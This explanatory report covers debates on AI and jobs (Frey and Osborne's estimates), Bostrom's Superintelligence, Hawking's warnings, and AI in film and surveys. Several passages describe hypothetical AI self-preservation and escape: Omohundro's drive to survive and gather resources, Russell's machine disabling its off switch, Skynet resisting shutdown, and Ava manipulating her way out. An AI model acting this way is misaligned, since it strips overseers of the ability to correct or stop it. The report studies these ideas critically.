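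Osborne and Frey answered both studies. They criticised the Mannheim economists most sharply for including sex, education and income in the calculation. By that method, a woman with a doctorate who drives a taxi is less likely to lose her job to self-driving cars than a man who has driven one for decades. They acknowledged that the OECD study avoided this mistake, but doubted that truck drivers' tasks differ enough from one another to explain a fall from 47 to 14 per cent. They also argued that firms can simplify varied tasks to suit the machine. Farm labourers in 1900 did different work in different soils and weather, but nearly all of those in rich countries eventually used tractors.

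Coelli and Borland, who criticise Frey and Osborne sharply elsewhere, give this reply some independent support. They also doubt that differences between workers in the same occupation explain the Mannheim result, and they attribute most of the gap to the survey's 39 broad occupational groups, which combine jobs that Frey and Osborne had separated. Osborne and Frey also argued, less convincingly, that their model was better because it predicted the original answers more accurately than the OECD's did. All these estimates depend on what one group of specialists thought about 70 occupations, so a model that reproduces those opinions well also reproduces their mistakes.

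Some of the group's judgements look doubtful. It decided that machines could do everything accountants and auditors do, which according to O*NET includes interviewing workers and advising company officials. It also assumed that all the necessary data would be available, although collecting information is a large part of many skilled jobs. Although Frey and Osborne regarded dexterity as an obstacle to automation, occupations that need more of it received higher probabilities on average. Coelli and Borland trace this result to the original yes-or-no answers, because it persisted when they tried simpler statistical models.

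### What happened to the jobs

Coelli and Borland also compared the probabilities with changes in American employment between 2013 and 2018. They tested whether occupations with higher probabilities had done worse than others, since they did not expect 47 per cent of jobs to have vanished. On a simple comparison, an occupation with a probability of 1 would have grown about 6.6 percentage points less over the five years than one with a probability of 0.

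Most of that difference disappeared once they accounted for whether the work was routine and whether it was manual or mental. The remaining 2.7 points could be due to chance. Routine office and sales jobs had grown by only about 1 per cent, while the other broad groups had grown by 11 or 12 per cent. The older theory about routine work could therefore explain the pattern without the new probabilities. High-risk occupations as a whole grew by about 7 per cent, and the number of personal care aides, supposedly at high risk, almost doubled to over 2 million. Occupations that need little dexterity grew less than those that need a moderate amount, which fits Frey and Osborne's theory better than their own probabilities do.

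*Oops*, published by ITIF, an American think tank that favours automation, extends the comparison to the end of 2021. Employment of insurance underwriters, whom ITIF ranks as the most exposed, had grown by 16.4 per cent since 2013, while employment of recreational therapists, the least exposed, had fallen by 8.9 per cent. Across all the occupations, the correlation between exposure and job loss was 0.26, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Differences in exposure therefore account for roughly 7 per cent (0.26 squared) of the variation in how occupations fared.

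ITIF's check is the cruder of the two because it doesn't account for other factors that affect employment. ITIF also wrongly says the 2013 paper claimed that "47 percent of jobs will be destroyed". It lists fashion models among the workers with little to fear from automation, but companies have since begun to generate digital models in large numbers. Still, both comparisons are evidence against using the probabilities to predict which jobs would shrink first. They cannot refute a claim about what is technically possible, and both end before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022.

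### What Frey and Osborne said after ChatGPT

ChatGPT and similar programs write text and computer code and hold conversations, and others make pictures. Frey and Osborne had thought creative and social work largely safe from automation. In 2013 they put the probability of automation at 0.04 for writers and for software developers who write applications, and at 0.11 for reporters. Ten years later, in *Generative AI and the Future of Work*, they asked whether they had underestimated how much machines would soon be able to do.

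Their answer was a partial yes. They now expected many jobs done at a distance to vanish, such as those of telemarketers, call-centre operators and travel agents. Telemarketers had been near the top of the 2013 ranking, but travel agents had been low risk, at about 0.10. They thought work that depends on meeting people would last longer, because trust grows in person and a chatbot has no body. They made a similar exception for physical work in unpredictable places, where progress had usually come from rearranging the work to suit the machine. Electric street lighting, for instance, replaced lamplighters without the need for robots that could climb ladders. For this reason they criticised economists who judge a job simply by the share of its tasks that a machine can do.

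Frey and Osborne thought AI was better at varying existing work than at creating something new, because a program does best when it has a clear target, such as the score in a video game, and nobody can specify a target for something entirely new. Frey told Fortune (2023) that the technology was suited to "sequels rather than breakthroughs". They also suspected that language models were close to their limits, because data was running short and training was expensive. That guess now looks wrong, since later models have gone far beyond GPT-4, the best one available when they wrote. Their conclusion that AI's errors would keep people involved in important decisions depends partly on the same guess.

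Frey and Osborne's *Jobs will be automated, but not because of the latest Generative AI* (2023) did not predict mass unemployment from these programs, which was the worry attached to their 47 per cent estimate. According to the Oxford Internet Institute, they expected the new tools to make many jobs easier for people with lower skills, and to expose creative professionals to more competition and lower wages. In 2013 they had advised low-skilled workers to acquire creative and social skills to keep ahead of the machines.

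In March 2023 the bank Goldman Sachs published a similar estimate, that generative AI could automate the equivalent of 300 million full-time jobs, the NZ Herald reported. The New Statesman complained that another paper, published when GPT-4 came out, relied on the "same faulty prediction techniques" as Frey and Osborne's.

### How *Superintelligence* reached its readers

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* set out at length the argument about loss of control that he had earlier made in academic papers. Oxford University Press published it in 2014, and it became a New York Times bestseller. The Oxford Martin School names Bill Gates, Elon Musk and Martin Rees among those who recommended it. All three were famous outside AI research, so their recommendations could bring the book to people who did not read philosophy journals.

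The school's promotion also drew on popular culture. *Nick Bostrom on artificial intelligence*, an interview it published in September 2014, mentions *The Terminator* in its opening sentence. Newspapers had brought the film into their coverage of the Cambridge centre two years earlier, but this time the university itself made the reference. The programme's publicity also used the fear of job loss, in a video called "Man vs Robot: How far would you go to keep your job?"

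The Oxford Martin School credits the book with helping to "shift the global view" of AI, and Bostrom says in his *Curriculum Vitae* that it helped start a global conversation. The school and Bostrom both had an interest in saying so, and neither offers a survey of what people believed before and after. Sales and endorsements are good evidence that the book reached many people, including some powerful ones, but not that it changed their minds. Rees, for one, was already persuaded. The school also mentions Musk's gift for research on AI risk, which came after he had recommended the book. The gift is the most concrete effect anyone has claimed for the book, though the order of events does not prove that the book prompted it.

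Thorstad and Tarsney offer the most developed criticism of the book, aimed at its central argument about whether intelligent machines would seek power. Their objections do not rule out the danger, but they remove much of the reason for thinking it likely. Critics of the 47 per cent estimate could compare it with employment figures within five years. Nobody can yet check a claim about machines more capable than any that exist in a similar way, so the dispute over the book has remained about reasoning.

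The two lines of research separated after 2015. The jobs paper led to an Oxford Martin Programme on the Future of Work, which Frey came to direct and the bank Citi supported. Bostrom continued at the Future of Humanity Institute until it closed.

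## Stephen Hawking's warnings, 2014 to 2018

Stephen Hawking, the Cambridge physicist famous for his work on black holes and his popular books, began to warn the public about AI in 2014, the year Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out. Until his death in March 2018 he made two separate arguments about intelligent machines. The first was that machines able to redesign themselves would surpass people, and would harm them if the machines' goals differed from theirs. The second was that if machines did the work, most people's standard of living would depend on whether the machines' owners shared the wealth.

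### A film review with four authors

Hawking wrote an article with Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the leading textbook on AI, after Russell saw the film *Transcendence*. Their co-authors were two physicists from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Max Tegmark and the Nobel laureate Frank Wilczek. Russell had gone to see the film because National Public Radio asked him about it in 2014. In the film, a terrorist shoots an AI professor at Berkeley, whose colleagues load his mind into a quantum computer before he dies, and the resulting superintelligence threatens to take over the world. In the interview *Stuart J. Russell*, Russell told the writer Martin Ford that he shrank down in his seat when the Berkeley computer science department appeared on the screen and the professor was shot. He said the article was a review of the film only "superficially".

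In *Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence*, Hawking and his co-authors described dangers in the near, medium and long term. In the near term, armed forces were considering weapons that choose and kill their own targets. In the medium term, AI might bring the economy "great wealth and great dislocation", a point they took from Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee's book *The Second Machine Age*. In the long term, machines might repeatedly improve their own design, as Good had suggested in 1965, until nobody could control them. The four gave the economy one sentence and spent most of the article on loss of control. But they wrote that AI's short-term impact depends on who controls it, while its long-term impact depends on whether anyone can. Hawking's later argument about the owners of machines applies the point about short-term impact.

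They complained that hardly anyone did serious research on these questions outside a few non-profit institutes, and named four: the Future of Life Institute, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the Cambridge centre and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. An earlier version, which the Future of Humanity Institute quoted, called the institutes "small". Three of the four authors advised the Cambridge centre, as the centre noted in *Complacency in the face of AI risk*, and Tegmark had co-founded the Future of Life Institute. The Independent ran the article in May with short biographies that mentioned neither connection, so readers could not have known that the authors were recommending their own associates. The ties don't discredit the appeal, since scientists who worry about a danger will naturally advise the few people studying it.

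The Independent put only Hawking's name in the headline, although the line below credited "a group of leading scientists". Haggstrom (2014) noted on a Swedish blog that this made Hawking look like the leader, and guessed from the style that Tegmark had done the writing. Other evidence suggests that the authors shared their material. They had compared humanity to people who learn that aliens will arrive in a few decades and reply that they will leave the lights on. TIME reports a similar joke in Russell's 2019 book *Human Compatible*. Another sentence, which asked "not only scientists, industrialists and generals" what they could do about AI, reappeared as Hawking's endorsement of Tegmark in *Life 3.0*. The text doesn't show which ideas were Hawking's own. The blogger Wei reposted part of the article in *We should take Skynet seriously*, a title that refers to the murderous computer network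 in the *Terminator* films.

### "The end of the human race"

Hawking's best-known remark, that full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race", appeared on 2 December 2014 in the BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind*. He was answering a question about his speech software. He had motor neurone disease and spoke through a computer, and he was launching a new system built by Intel with help from a company whose program learned how he wrote and suggested his next word. Before giving the warning, he said that such primitive forms of AI had proved very useful.

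Hawking's reason was that a machine that matched people would "take off on its own" and improve its own design at "an ever increasing rate", while people, held back by slow biological evolution, "couldn't compete, and would be superseded". Much of this argument depends on the rate continuing to increase. If a machine's first redesign takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the one before, the machine completes ten redesigns in under two years, less than a tenth of a human generation. But if each redesign is harder than the last and takes twice as long, the machine completes only six in a century. Hawking gave no reason to expect redesigns to speed up rather than slow down.

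Machines could overtake people without wiping them out. Rollo Carpenter, who created the chatbot Cleverbot, told the BBC that a machine cleverer than people might help them infinitely, ignore and sideline them, or conceivably destroy them. Hawking's argument also needed a premise about what the machine would be trying to do, but he gave none in the published remarks.

Journalists reported Hawking's warning about human extinction but little else that he said. A BBC video page, *Stephen Hawking*, refers to the end of the human race in its headline, although in the summary below he sees "many benefits" in new technology "but also some risks". The French news agency AFP opened its report with references to HAL, *I, Robot* and *The Terminator*. TIME quoted him first in a list of "very smart people" who thought AI could be humanity's downfall. The main BBC story mentioned the fear that machines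 would soon destroy millions of jobs, but the reporter included this as background and did not suggest that Hawking had raised it.

### The answers on Reddit

Hawking supplied the missing step ten months later, in a question-and-answer session on the discussion site Reddit. The session was part of a publicity campaign by the telephone company Nokia and the magazine *Wired*. Darrow (2015) announced it on 27 July 2015 in the Fortune article *Here's your chance to ask super-genius Stephen Hawking (almost) anything*, and people posted more than 9,000 comments. Hawking chose some questions and published his answers on 8 October. ZME Science, among others, wrongly dates the answers to July.

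One question came from a teacher who regularly had what he called "The Terminator Conversation" with his students. He told them that the danger was badly understood code, and that journalists wrongly presented Hawking as a believer in evil machines. Hawking agreed that the media often misrepresented people. "The real risk with AI isn't malice but competence", he wrote (Tegmark, 2015, *Hawking Reddit AMA on AI*). He gave the example of a person in charge of a hydroelectric project who has nothing against ants but builds a dam that will flood an anthill. A very capable machine with goals unlike ours could treat people the same way.

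A biologist raised a harder objection, that living things compete for resources because billions of years of selection favoured those that did, and nobody has bred machines in that way. Hawking accepted that a designed machine could in principle have any goal. But he cited Omohundro's argument that it would "probably develop a drive to survive and acquire more resources", since both help with almost any goal. He thought the danger would begin when a machine becomes better than people at designing AI. These answers make a much better argument than the BBC remark, because they explain why a fast machine might also be harmful.

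Another user asked about technological unemployment. Hawking replied that if machines produce everything people need, everyone can enjoy "a life of luxurious leisure" provided the wealth is shared. But most people could end up "miserably poor" if the machines' owners successfully lobby against redistribution. He thought the trend so far was towards the second outcome. This argument does not require superintelligence or disobedient machines.

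Headline writers now chose his other argument, about inequality. Mic's *Stephen Hawking Says Capitalism Is Way Scarier Than the Robot Takeover* credited him with a comparison he had not made. He had answered two separate questions and ranked neither danger above the other. The World Economic Forum's *Stephen Hawking* had a more accurate headline about inequality. When he died, Boing Boing's *Stephen Hawking's final words to the internet* (2018) said that he saw capitalism, not robots, as the problem, although in the same session he had compared humanity to ants in the path of a dam. The organisers' press release, Nokia's *Stephen Hawking Answers Questions About The Future Of Technology, Artificial Intelligence* (2015), cut the opening words "If machines produce everything we need", which made his answer about an imagined future read more like a forecast.

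### Two statements in the autumn of 2016

On 19 October 2016 Hawking spoke at the opening of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge. He repeated several sentences from the 2014 article almost word for word and said that nothing better, or else nothing worse, than powerful AI would ever have happened to people. His list of dangers included autonomous weapons, "new ways for the few to oppress the many", great disruption to the economy, and an AI with "a will of its own" in conflict with ours. That last phrase is closer to the rebellious robots of film than to his own example of the dam, so his wording contributed to the confusion in the press. The University of Cambridge's news story, *The best or worst thing to happen to humanity*, quotes him on weapons and oppression but omits his sentence about the economy, though the full speech is printed below it.

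Six weeks later, he discussed AI almost entirely in terms of its effect on work. In *This is the most dangerous time for our planet*, a column for The Guardian, Hawking (2016) tried to explain why Britons had voted to leave the European Union and Americans had elected Donald Trump. He wrote that automation had already "decimated" factory jobs and that AI would probably destroy many middle-class ones, leaving "only the most caring, creative or supervisory roles". Internet companies let a few people make enormous profits while employing very few others. He called this inevitable and a form of progress, but "socially destructive". He wanted the rich to share more, and governments to retrain people and support them financially while they learned.

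The column lists climate change, food production, overpopulation, the loss of other species, disease and ocean acidification as dangers to humanity, but does not mention machines that escape control. On jobs, Hawking was bolder than he had been on Reddit, where he had described what would follow if machines produced everything. In the column, he predicted that AI would take middle-class work, and cited no research.

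Outlets emphasised different parts of Hawking's article. The World Economic Forum's *This will be the impact of automation and AI on jobs* added evidence he had left out, the Oxford figure of 47 per cent, which it described as something researchers had "predicted". It also noted that he had earlier feared AI "for a different reason", making it one of the few reports to keep his two arguments separate. IBTimes UK's *Election of Trump and Brexit vote part of 'most dangerous time'* was about politics. *Hawking on existential risk, inequality, and humility* (2016), from CSER, the Cambridge centre he advised, put existential risk first and quoted his passage on the environment.

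### The last interviews and the posthumous book

In November 2017 Hawking returned to the control argument, telling *Wired* that AI might become a new form of life that outperforms people, as Emily Price (2017) reported in *Stephen Hawking Sounds the Alarm on Artificial Intelligence*. His last book, *Brief Answers to the Big Questions*, appeared in October 2018, seven months after his death. The passages quoted by de Haldevang (2018), in *These were Stephen Hawking's last bold predictions on AI, superhumans, and aliens*, include the ant analogy he had used on Reddit and the phrase "will of its own" from his 2016 speech. Hawking also asked what an accident like the 2010 "Flash Crash" would look like with autonomous weapons. In that crash, share prices collapsed within minutes, and trading programs played a part.

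De Haldevang opened with Hawking's forecast that some people would use gene editing to make themselves superhuman, rather than with AI or work. Much as in the BBC interview, Hawking reasoned that beings who redesign themselves at an ever-increasing rate leave the rest behind, and that unimproved humans cannot compete. This had alarmed him when he applied it to machines in 2014, but it seemed to appeal to him when applied to people, since he wrote that there was "no time to wait" for evolution to make humanity more intelligent and better natured. In a New Statesman review quoted by Mind Matters (2018), Michael Brooks found the book "strangely timid" about humanity's future and complained of "odd truisms".

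### Was it too early to worry?

Many AI researchers doubted Hawking's warnings. In Ingham and Mollard (2014), *Artificial intelligence*, Jean-Gabriel Ganascia, an AI expert and philosopher in Paris, said Hawking had "no evidence" that machines would develop independently of people. Tony Cohn of Leeds University said that robots still lacked the common sense needed in noisy, cluttered places, and that full AI was many decades away. Experts had been promising it within 15 to 25 years since the field began in 1956. In Sherman (2015), *Many scientists dismiss the fear of robots*, the inventor Jeff Hawkins, whose company worked on machine intelligence, denied that the technology then being built could lead to an intelligence explosion. He said people could "easily change direction" if a new threat appeared. If he was right, delaying safety work would do no harm, and researchers would by then know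 much more about the machines they had to make safe.

Hawking replied that nobody knew when human-level AI would arrive, and he told Reddit users to distrust anyone who was sure that it would, or would not, happen in their lifetime. He said that making it safe might take decades, so work should start at once "rather than the night before" someone switches it on. The World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014) cited a survey in which leading AI scientists expected machines to do most human jobs at some point this century, but found the date very hard to predict. If experts have been wrong about dates for sixty years, that is reason to doubt Cohn's "many decades" as much as the optimists' fifteen years.

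Russell liked to tell a story about nuclear physics. On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford declared that nobody would ever extract energy from atoms. Leo Szilard read this the next morning, was annoyed, and thought of the nuclear chain reaction about sixteen hours after Rutherford had spoken. The story shows that an expert can be badly wrong, though one could find as many stories of breakthroughs that never came. It is relevant to Hawkins's plan to wait, which depends on having a warning period. In 1967 the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff doubted that there would be one. In a passage reprinted by The Conversation, he expected researchers to go from no experience of serious machine intelligence to a very intelligent machine within "a month or so".

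Russell also disputed the idea that people could simply switch off a dangerous machine. He compared it to saying that beating a champion Go program is easy because you just put the stones in the right places. In his example, a clever machine told to fetch coffee disables its off switch, for the same reason as Omohundro's chess robot. His remedy was to build machines that remain uncertain about what people want. Such a machine would let a person switch it off, because the person might know it was about to do something unwelcome. In a simplified mathematical model, the machine becomes less willing to be switched off as it becomes more certain of its goal.

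Huw Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, defended early concern with a rule from aviation and other dangerous work: the worse a possible failure, the less likely it must be before people can safely ignore it. The rule is a reason not to dismiss the danger merely because it is improbable. But it does not provide the evidence Ganascia wanted, or help people decide how much money or attention a poorly understood danger deserves.

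### The economists' answer on jobs

David Autor, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, gave the main objection to the job claims in Sherman's article several months before Hawking made his own claims about jobs. He argued that people can do many things they cannot explain, such as driving a car, and that programmers struggle to automate these tasks. Autor also said that journalists and experts exaggerated how much machines replace workers and overlooked how much machines complement them. A machine that does part of a job can make the rest of the worker's effort more valuable.

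This counts against the Guardian column, in which Hawking mentioned jobs that AI would destroy but none that it might create or improve. It has little bearing on the Reddit answer, which began by supposing that machines already produced everything. Machine learning has also weakened Autor's first point, as Frey and Osborne had argued in 2013.

Russell agreed with part of each side. He told Ford that people overestimated what existing AI could do and how easily companies could adopt it. But he expected repetitive jobs to disappear, because employers were already "using humans as robots". He thought retraining was a poor answer for large countries, which need a few million data scientists, not a billion. The worst economic outcome, he thought, was a super-rich class that owned the machines, a class of servants, and everyone else with nothing to do. This is close to the second possibility Hawking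 described on Reddit.

The think tank ITIF (2016) gave its annual Luddite Award, named after the English workers who smashed textile machines, to "alarmists" about an AI apocalypse, who had won 27 per cent of a public vote among ten candidates. ITIF's president, Robert Atkinson, singled out Hawking and the businessman Elon Musk, arguing that frightening people about extinction would reduce support for AI research and so deprive the economy of productivity, jobs and higher wages. *Spike those "Luddite" Awards*, published in ACM Ubiquity, replied that not all innovation is good. ITIF's announcement offered no evidence that Hawking's warnings had slowed any research, and Atkinson conceded that Musk was one of the biggest investors in AI research.

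### Why listen to a physicist?

In *Exploring expanding expertise*, Galanos (2019) examined the warnings of 2014 to 2018 and called Hawking and others like him "expanding experts", people with undoubted standing in one field who make pronouncements about another. He traced the effect of their statements on policy documents in the European Union, Britain and the United States, and found AI experts largely missing from the debate. These documents are better evidence of influence than headlines are, but they don't show what the public believed.

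The technology critic Leonardo Impett, in *Prometheus Wired*, attributed the physicists' prominence to the fact that popular science writers are nearly always physicists, and usually cosmologists, because they can talk excitingly about the far future. In his review of Tegmark's book, he complained that Tegmark recognised no limits except the laws of physics and dismissed the practical difficulties of building such a machine. The same criticism applies to the 2014 article, which argued that no physical law prevents matter from computing better than a brain does. A physicist can say that with authority, but it leaves open how hard the machine would be to build, when anyone will manage it and what it would do.

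One reply is that Hawking was not the only one making the argument. Russell was a leading AI researcher, and Hawking credited the point about survival and resources to Omohundro, a computer scientist. Readers could check the reasoning without trusting Hawking. That defends the argument, but not how newspapers presented it, since The Independent put Hawking in the headline even though Russell had co-written the article. Some people welcomed the attention to Hawking. Daniela Cerqui, an anthropologist in Lausanne, told AFP she was pleased that someone from the "hard sciences" had spoken out, because she had been saying the same thing for years.

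Hawking had even less authority on the economy, and he knew his fame could achieve little. In the Guardian column, he recalled warning voters that leaving the European Union would damage British science. He wrote that they took no more notice of him than of the politicians, artists, businessmen and celebrities who gave the same advice.

### How the claims have aged

Later progress in AI has weakened the objection that Hawking spoke too early more than any other. In 2018 Russell still named two large gaps: machines could not read a chemistry textbook and then solve real exam problems, and they could not plan over long periods. AI systems can now do the first and, increasingly, the second. Interest in superintelligence also extends beyond philosophers and physicists. *Artificial Intelligence, Existential Risk, and Why We Should Pay Attention* reports that OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft AI have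 all publicly said they intend to build it.

The dispute over whether such machines would be dangerous continues, now among people who work on AI. In *Does AI pose an existential risk?* (Snoswell, Shafiabady and colleagues, 2025), Niusha Shafiabady answered yes, because leading models were rapidly gaining general abilities. Aaron Snoswell answered that any existential risks are "in our decisions", not in the code. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) accepts that nobody fully understands how current models work inside, but denies that this proves they have a strategy of their own. Thorstad's 2026 criticism also applies to Hawking, who argued that a machine would "probably" pursue survival and resources because they would be useful to it, but did not show how far it would go to get them.

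Hawking's Reddit answer about wealth has held up better than his column about jobs. In Restrepo's model, the owners of computers receive nearly all the income, much as Hawking feared. But average wages still rise, so most people could receive a tiny share of income without becoming "miserably poor", an outcome Hawking did not consider. His list of surviving occupations looks less accurate. He expected creative work to be among the last to be automated, but programs that write and draw have since made it one of the most exposed.

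## Robots in film, television and news pictures

Journalists mentioned *The Terminator* when Cambridge announced its centre in 2012, and again when Hawking gave his warning in 2014. In James Cameron's 1984 film, a defence computer called Skynet starts a nuclear war and sends a robot disguised as a man back in time to murder the mother of a future rebel leader. The 1991 sequel explains that Skynet fought back because its operators panicked when it became self-aware and tried to switch it off. This motive resembles Omohundro's argument about the chess robot, but the film covers it in a few lines of dialogue, and newspapers borrow the image of the metal skeleton with red eyes, which suggests only malice.

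Some later films have no war. In *Her* (2013), a lonely man falls in love with his computer's operating system, which eventually outgrows people and leaves with others of its kind. He earns his living by writing personal letters for strangers, which a language model could now do, but his job is never at risk in the film. In *Ex Machina* (2014), a robot called Ava persuades a young programmer to help her escape, then leaves him locked in. She need not hate him to do this, because he is no longer useful to her, and in that respect the film is closer to Bostrom's argument than *The Terminator* is. In *Transcendence*, the film that prompted Hawking's article, the uploaded researcher heals the sick and cleans up polluted land while gaining control over the people he heals. *Attitudes towards AI counseling* lists *Ex Machina* and *Transcendence* with *The Terminator* as portrayals of AI as hostile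 and manipulative, which is a harsh description of the researcher in *Transcendence*.

The television series *Humans* (2015–2018) deals more with work. Families buy lifelike androids, called synths, to cook, clean and look after old people. A bright teenager sees no point in training as a doctor when a synth will soon be able to do the job, and angry crowds protest against the machines. Even so, the main plot follows a few synths who have secretly become conscious and are on the run. The short campaign film *Slaughterbots* (2017), which the Future of Life Institute made with Stuart Russell, shows palm-sized drones that recognise faces and kill students and politicians. The drones do exactly what their users want, and the film is about neither superintelligence nor job loss.

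Machine uprisings were still a popular film subject in 2025. In *Mission: Impossible – The Final Reckoning*, a bodiless AI called the Entity takes over the world's nuclear arsenals, and in *M3GAN 2.0* a murderous doll returns to fight a military robot. Park Chan-wook's *No Other Choice*, from the same year, is about job loss. A sacked paper-mill manager murders his rivals for a new job and ends up almost alone in an automated mill. In the documentary *The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist* (2026), a director who is about to become a father asks AI pessimists and optimists what sort of world his child will live in.

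### Why uprisings make better films than unemployment

*Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter*, a review that the Royal Society published in 2018 with Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, explains why film and television favour humanlike machines and disasters. Both media need bodies on the screen, and the easiest way to put a machine into a human drama is to have an actor play it. Stories also need conflict, so writers find it much easier to hold an audience with a disaster than with a perfect world. Studios narrow the choice further because they prefer films that resemble earlier successes. The director Lana Wachowski complained that "originality cannot be economically modelled", and in 2018 a sixth Terminator film was on its way.

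Unemployment fits these requirements badly. Suppose an insurance firm buys a program and does not replace two clerks who retire. Other firms do the same, and after ten years a clerk's pay has fallen behind everyone else's. Nobody has attacked anyone, and there is no machine for a hero to destroy. Writers who take up the subject tend to add a conflict from elsewhere, such as the murders in *No Other Choice* or the fugitives in *Humans*. Čapek did much the same with the robots' revolt in *R.U.R.*

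The review has some rough evidence that fiction favours the fear of superintelligent machines over the fear of mass job loss. Its list of eleven subjects that stories about AI explore includes parenting, war, enslavement and immortality, but not employment. An analysis of more than 100,000 film subtitles, which a researcher presented at one of the project's workshops, found that control and its loss come up repeatedly in films about AI. Neither the list nor the analysis compares how often uprisings and redundancies appear, though the films above suggest that uprisings are more common.

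### The AI Narratives review

The review came out of four workshops in 2017 and 2018, where more than 150 people, including AI researchers, film scholars, journalists and politicians, discussed how the English-speaking West imagines AI. It summarises those discussions and does not systematically survey research, so its claims about how stories affect the public are mostly informed opinion.

Its first criticism is that people picture intelligent machines in human form, because they regard themselves as the model of intelligence and imagine machines doing human jobs. They also give the machines exaggerated male or female bodies, like those of the muscular Terminator and the beautiful Ava. In *Ex Machina*, the man who judges whether Ava has a human-like mind is someone her maker chose because he would be attracted to her. One exception is E. M. Forster's story *The Machine Stops*, in which people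 depend completely on a vast system that nobody can repair when it fails. They lose control of their future without any rebellion by the machine, which few films have portrayed.

The review also criticises stories for going to extremes, with AI either abolishing disease or enslaving everyone, and objects to the narrow range of people who write them. Beth Singler, an anthropologist who worked on the project, says in the University of Cambridge's *From Homer to HAL* that most of the stories are "written for and by young, white men". Women and people of colour have more trouble getting funding and a platform for their stories, so other ideas of what AI might be for reach fewer people.

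In Britain, intelligent machines are most often represented by the Terminator, but in Japan they are most often represented by Doraemon, a podgy blue robot cat. Japanese fiction also tends to give AI a body, and more often makes it a friend or a tool than a slave, so a body alone does not make a machine frightening. The Royal Society's press release *Why portrayals and perceptions of AI matter* (2018) put the contrast between the Terminator and Doraemon near the top, which helped to keep the Terminator in circulation even though the release was critical of the image.

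The participants worried that implausible robots would distract people from biased decisions, lost privacy and unreliable software. Similarly, they thought a debate about robots replacing workers one for one would miss new kinds of business and the effects on particular tasks. But their view of which fears were false depended partly on how far off human-like AI seemed. According to the review, it might take "decades or centuries", if it is possible at all. Progress since 2018 has been much faster than that estimate suggests.

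The review's recommendations are mild. It says that controlling the stories people tell is neither possible nor desirable. It recommends that researchers be open about uncertainty and talk about ordinary uses of AI, and suggests ant colonies or human organisations as alternative images of intelligence. It also recommends a wider range of storytellers and more occasions for the public to question scientists.

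### Four hopes and the fears that go with them

In *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality* (2019), Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal sort the hopes and fears they found in 300 fictional and non-fictional works into four pairs. The hope for *ease*, a life free of work, comes with the fear of *obsolescence*, or becoming redundant. The hope for *dominance*, using AI to gain power over others, comes with the fear of an *uprising*, in which AI turns against its makers. The other two pairs match the hope for a much longer life with the fear of losing one's identity, and the hope for machines that satisfy every desire with the fear that people will no longer need each other.

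Cave and Dihal connect each hope to its fear through control. A household enjoys its leisure and an army defeats its enemies while their machines obey, but both are in trouble if they lose control. This helps explain why the fears of job loss and of superintelligence so often appear together, since both can begin with a hope being fulfilled. But "control" covers two situations. In an uprising nobody controls the machine, whereas a worker can become obsolete while the machine's owner still controls it, as Hawking pointed out when he wrote about sharing the wealth.

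Cave and Dihal then tested the scheme on the British public with Kate Coughlan of the BBC. For their paper, *Scary Robots*, a market research firm surveyed 1,078 people and weighted the answers to represent the UK population. The 15 per cent who had not heard of AI, or were not sure, answered no further questions about it. The others read eight statements of hopes and fears, in random order and not labelled as either. They said whether they had heard each idea in the media or in conversation, then rated on ten-point scales how they felt about it and how likely they thought it was. The table counts answers at the three points nearest the relevant end of each scale.

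| Idea | What AI might do | Had heard it | Excited | Concerned | Thought it likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ease | Make daily life easier by doing more tasks | 53% | 29% | 13% | 48% |
| Obsolescence | Replace the need for people in jobs, relationships and socialising | 55% | 8% | 51% | 35% |
| Dominance | Strengthen the military with smarter weapons | 30% | 17% | 34% | 42% |
| Uprising | Let computers become more powerful than people | 44% | 7% | 45% | 30% |
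| Immortality | Improve medicine so much that people live for ever | 19% | 25% | 21% | 19% |
| Inhumanity | Enhance bodies until people are more machine than human | 13% | 8% | 38% | 12% |
| Gratification | Become the perfect friend | 16% | 11% | 30% | 18% |
| Alienation | Become better company than people | 20% | 8% | 51% | 18% |

In the survey by Cave and colleagues, only ease and immortality excited more people than they worried. Obsolescence scored higher than uprising on recognition, concern and likelihood. Between 33 and 40 per cent of each age group expected obsolescence to affect them in their lifetime, against 20 to 23 per cent for uprising. If people took their fears mainly from films, uprising should have scored higher. The comparison is a little unfair, though. Cave and colleagues admit that the statement about obsolescence mixed jobs with friendship, so some of the concern may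 have been about loneliness. The statement about uprising was also mild, because it described computers becoming more powerful than people, which can happen without an attack.

Other answers also make it hard to blame films and newspapers. When 622 people described AI in their own words, a quarter mentioned robots, but only 14 mentioned fiction, and two of those named *The Terminator*. Tabloid newspapers often print pictures of the Terminator beside harmless stories about AI, yet people with lower incomes and less education were less likely to have heard of the uprising idea (39 per cent, against 47 per cent of the better off). Men were more likely than women to have heard of it. Cave and colleagues suggest this may be because writers long aimed science fiction at teenage boys, which would mean that fiction had some influence.

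About 62 per cent of the people surveyed also disagreed that they could influence how AI develops, and one asked, "Who is going to listen to an 80 year old?"

### What newspapers say about AI

The text of news coverage has been more optimistic than its pictures. For *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Fast and Horvitz searched more than three million New York Times articles from 1986 to 2016 and found over 8,000 paragraphs that mentioned AI or robots. They paid three people to read each paragraph, rate its optimism and mark which hopes and concerns from a list it expressed. Throughout the thirty years, optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one.

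Both fears grew within that cheerful coverage. The share of AI articles that mentioned losing control of AI more than tripled from its 1980s level. Worries about jobs rose sharply in the later years, while the idea that AI would make work easier or unnecessary became less common. Coverage of AI as a whole began to climb steeply in late 2009, three years before the Cambridge headlines. The figures for particular fears are rough, because loss of control came up only 231 times in thirty years and Fast and Horvitz counted a concern if just one of the three readers had marked it. When they checked this rule on paragraphs marked as expressing concern about military uses of AI, about a fifth did not express it.

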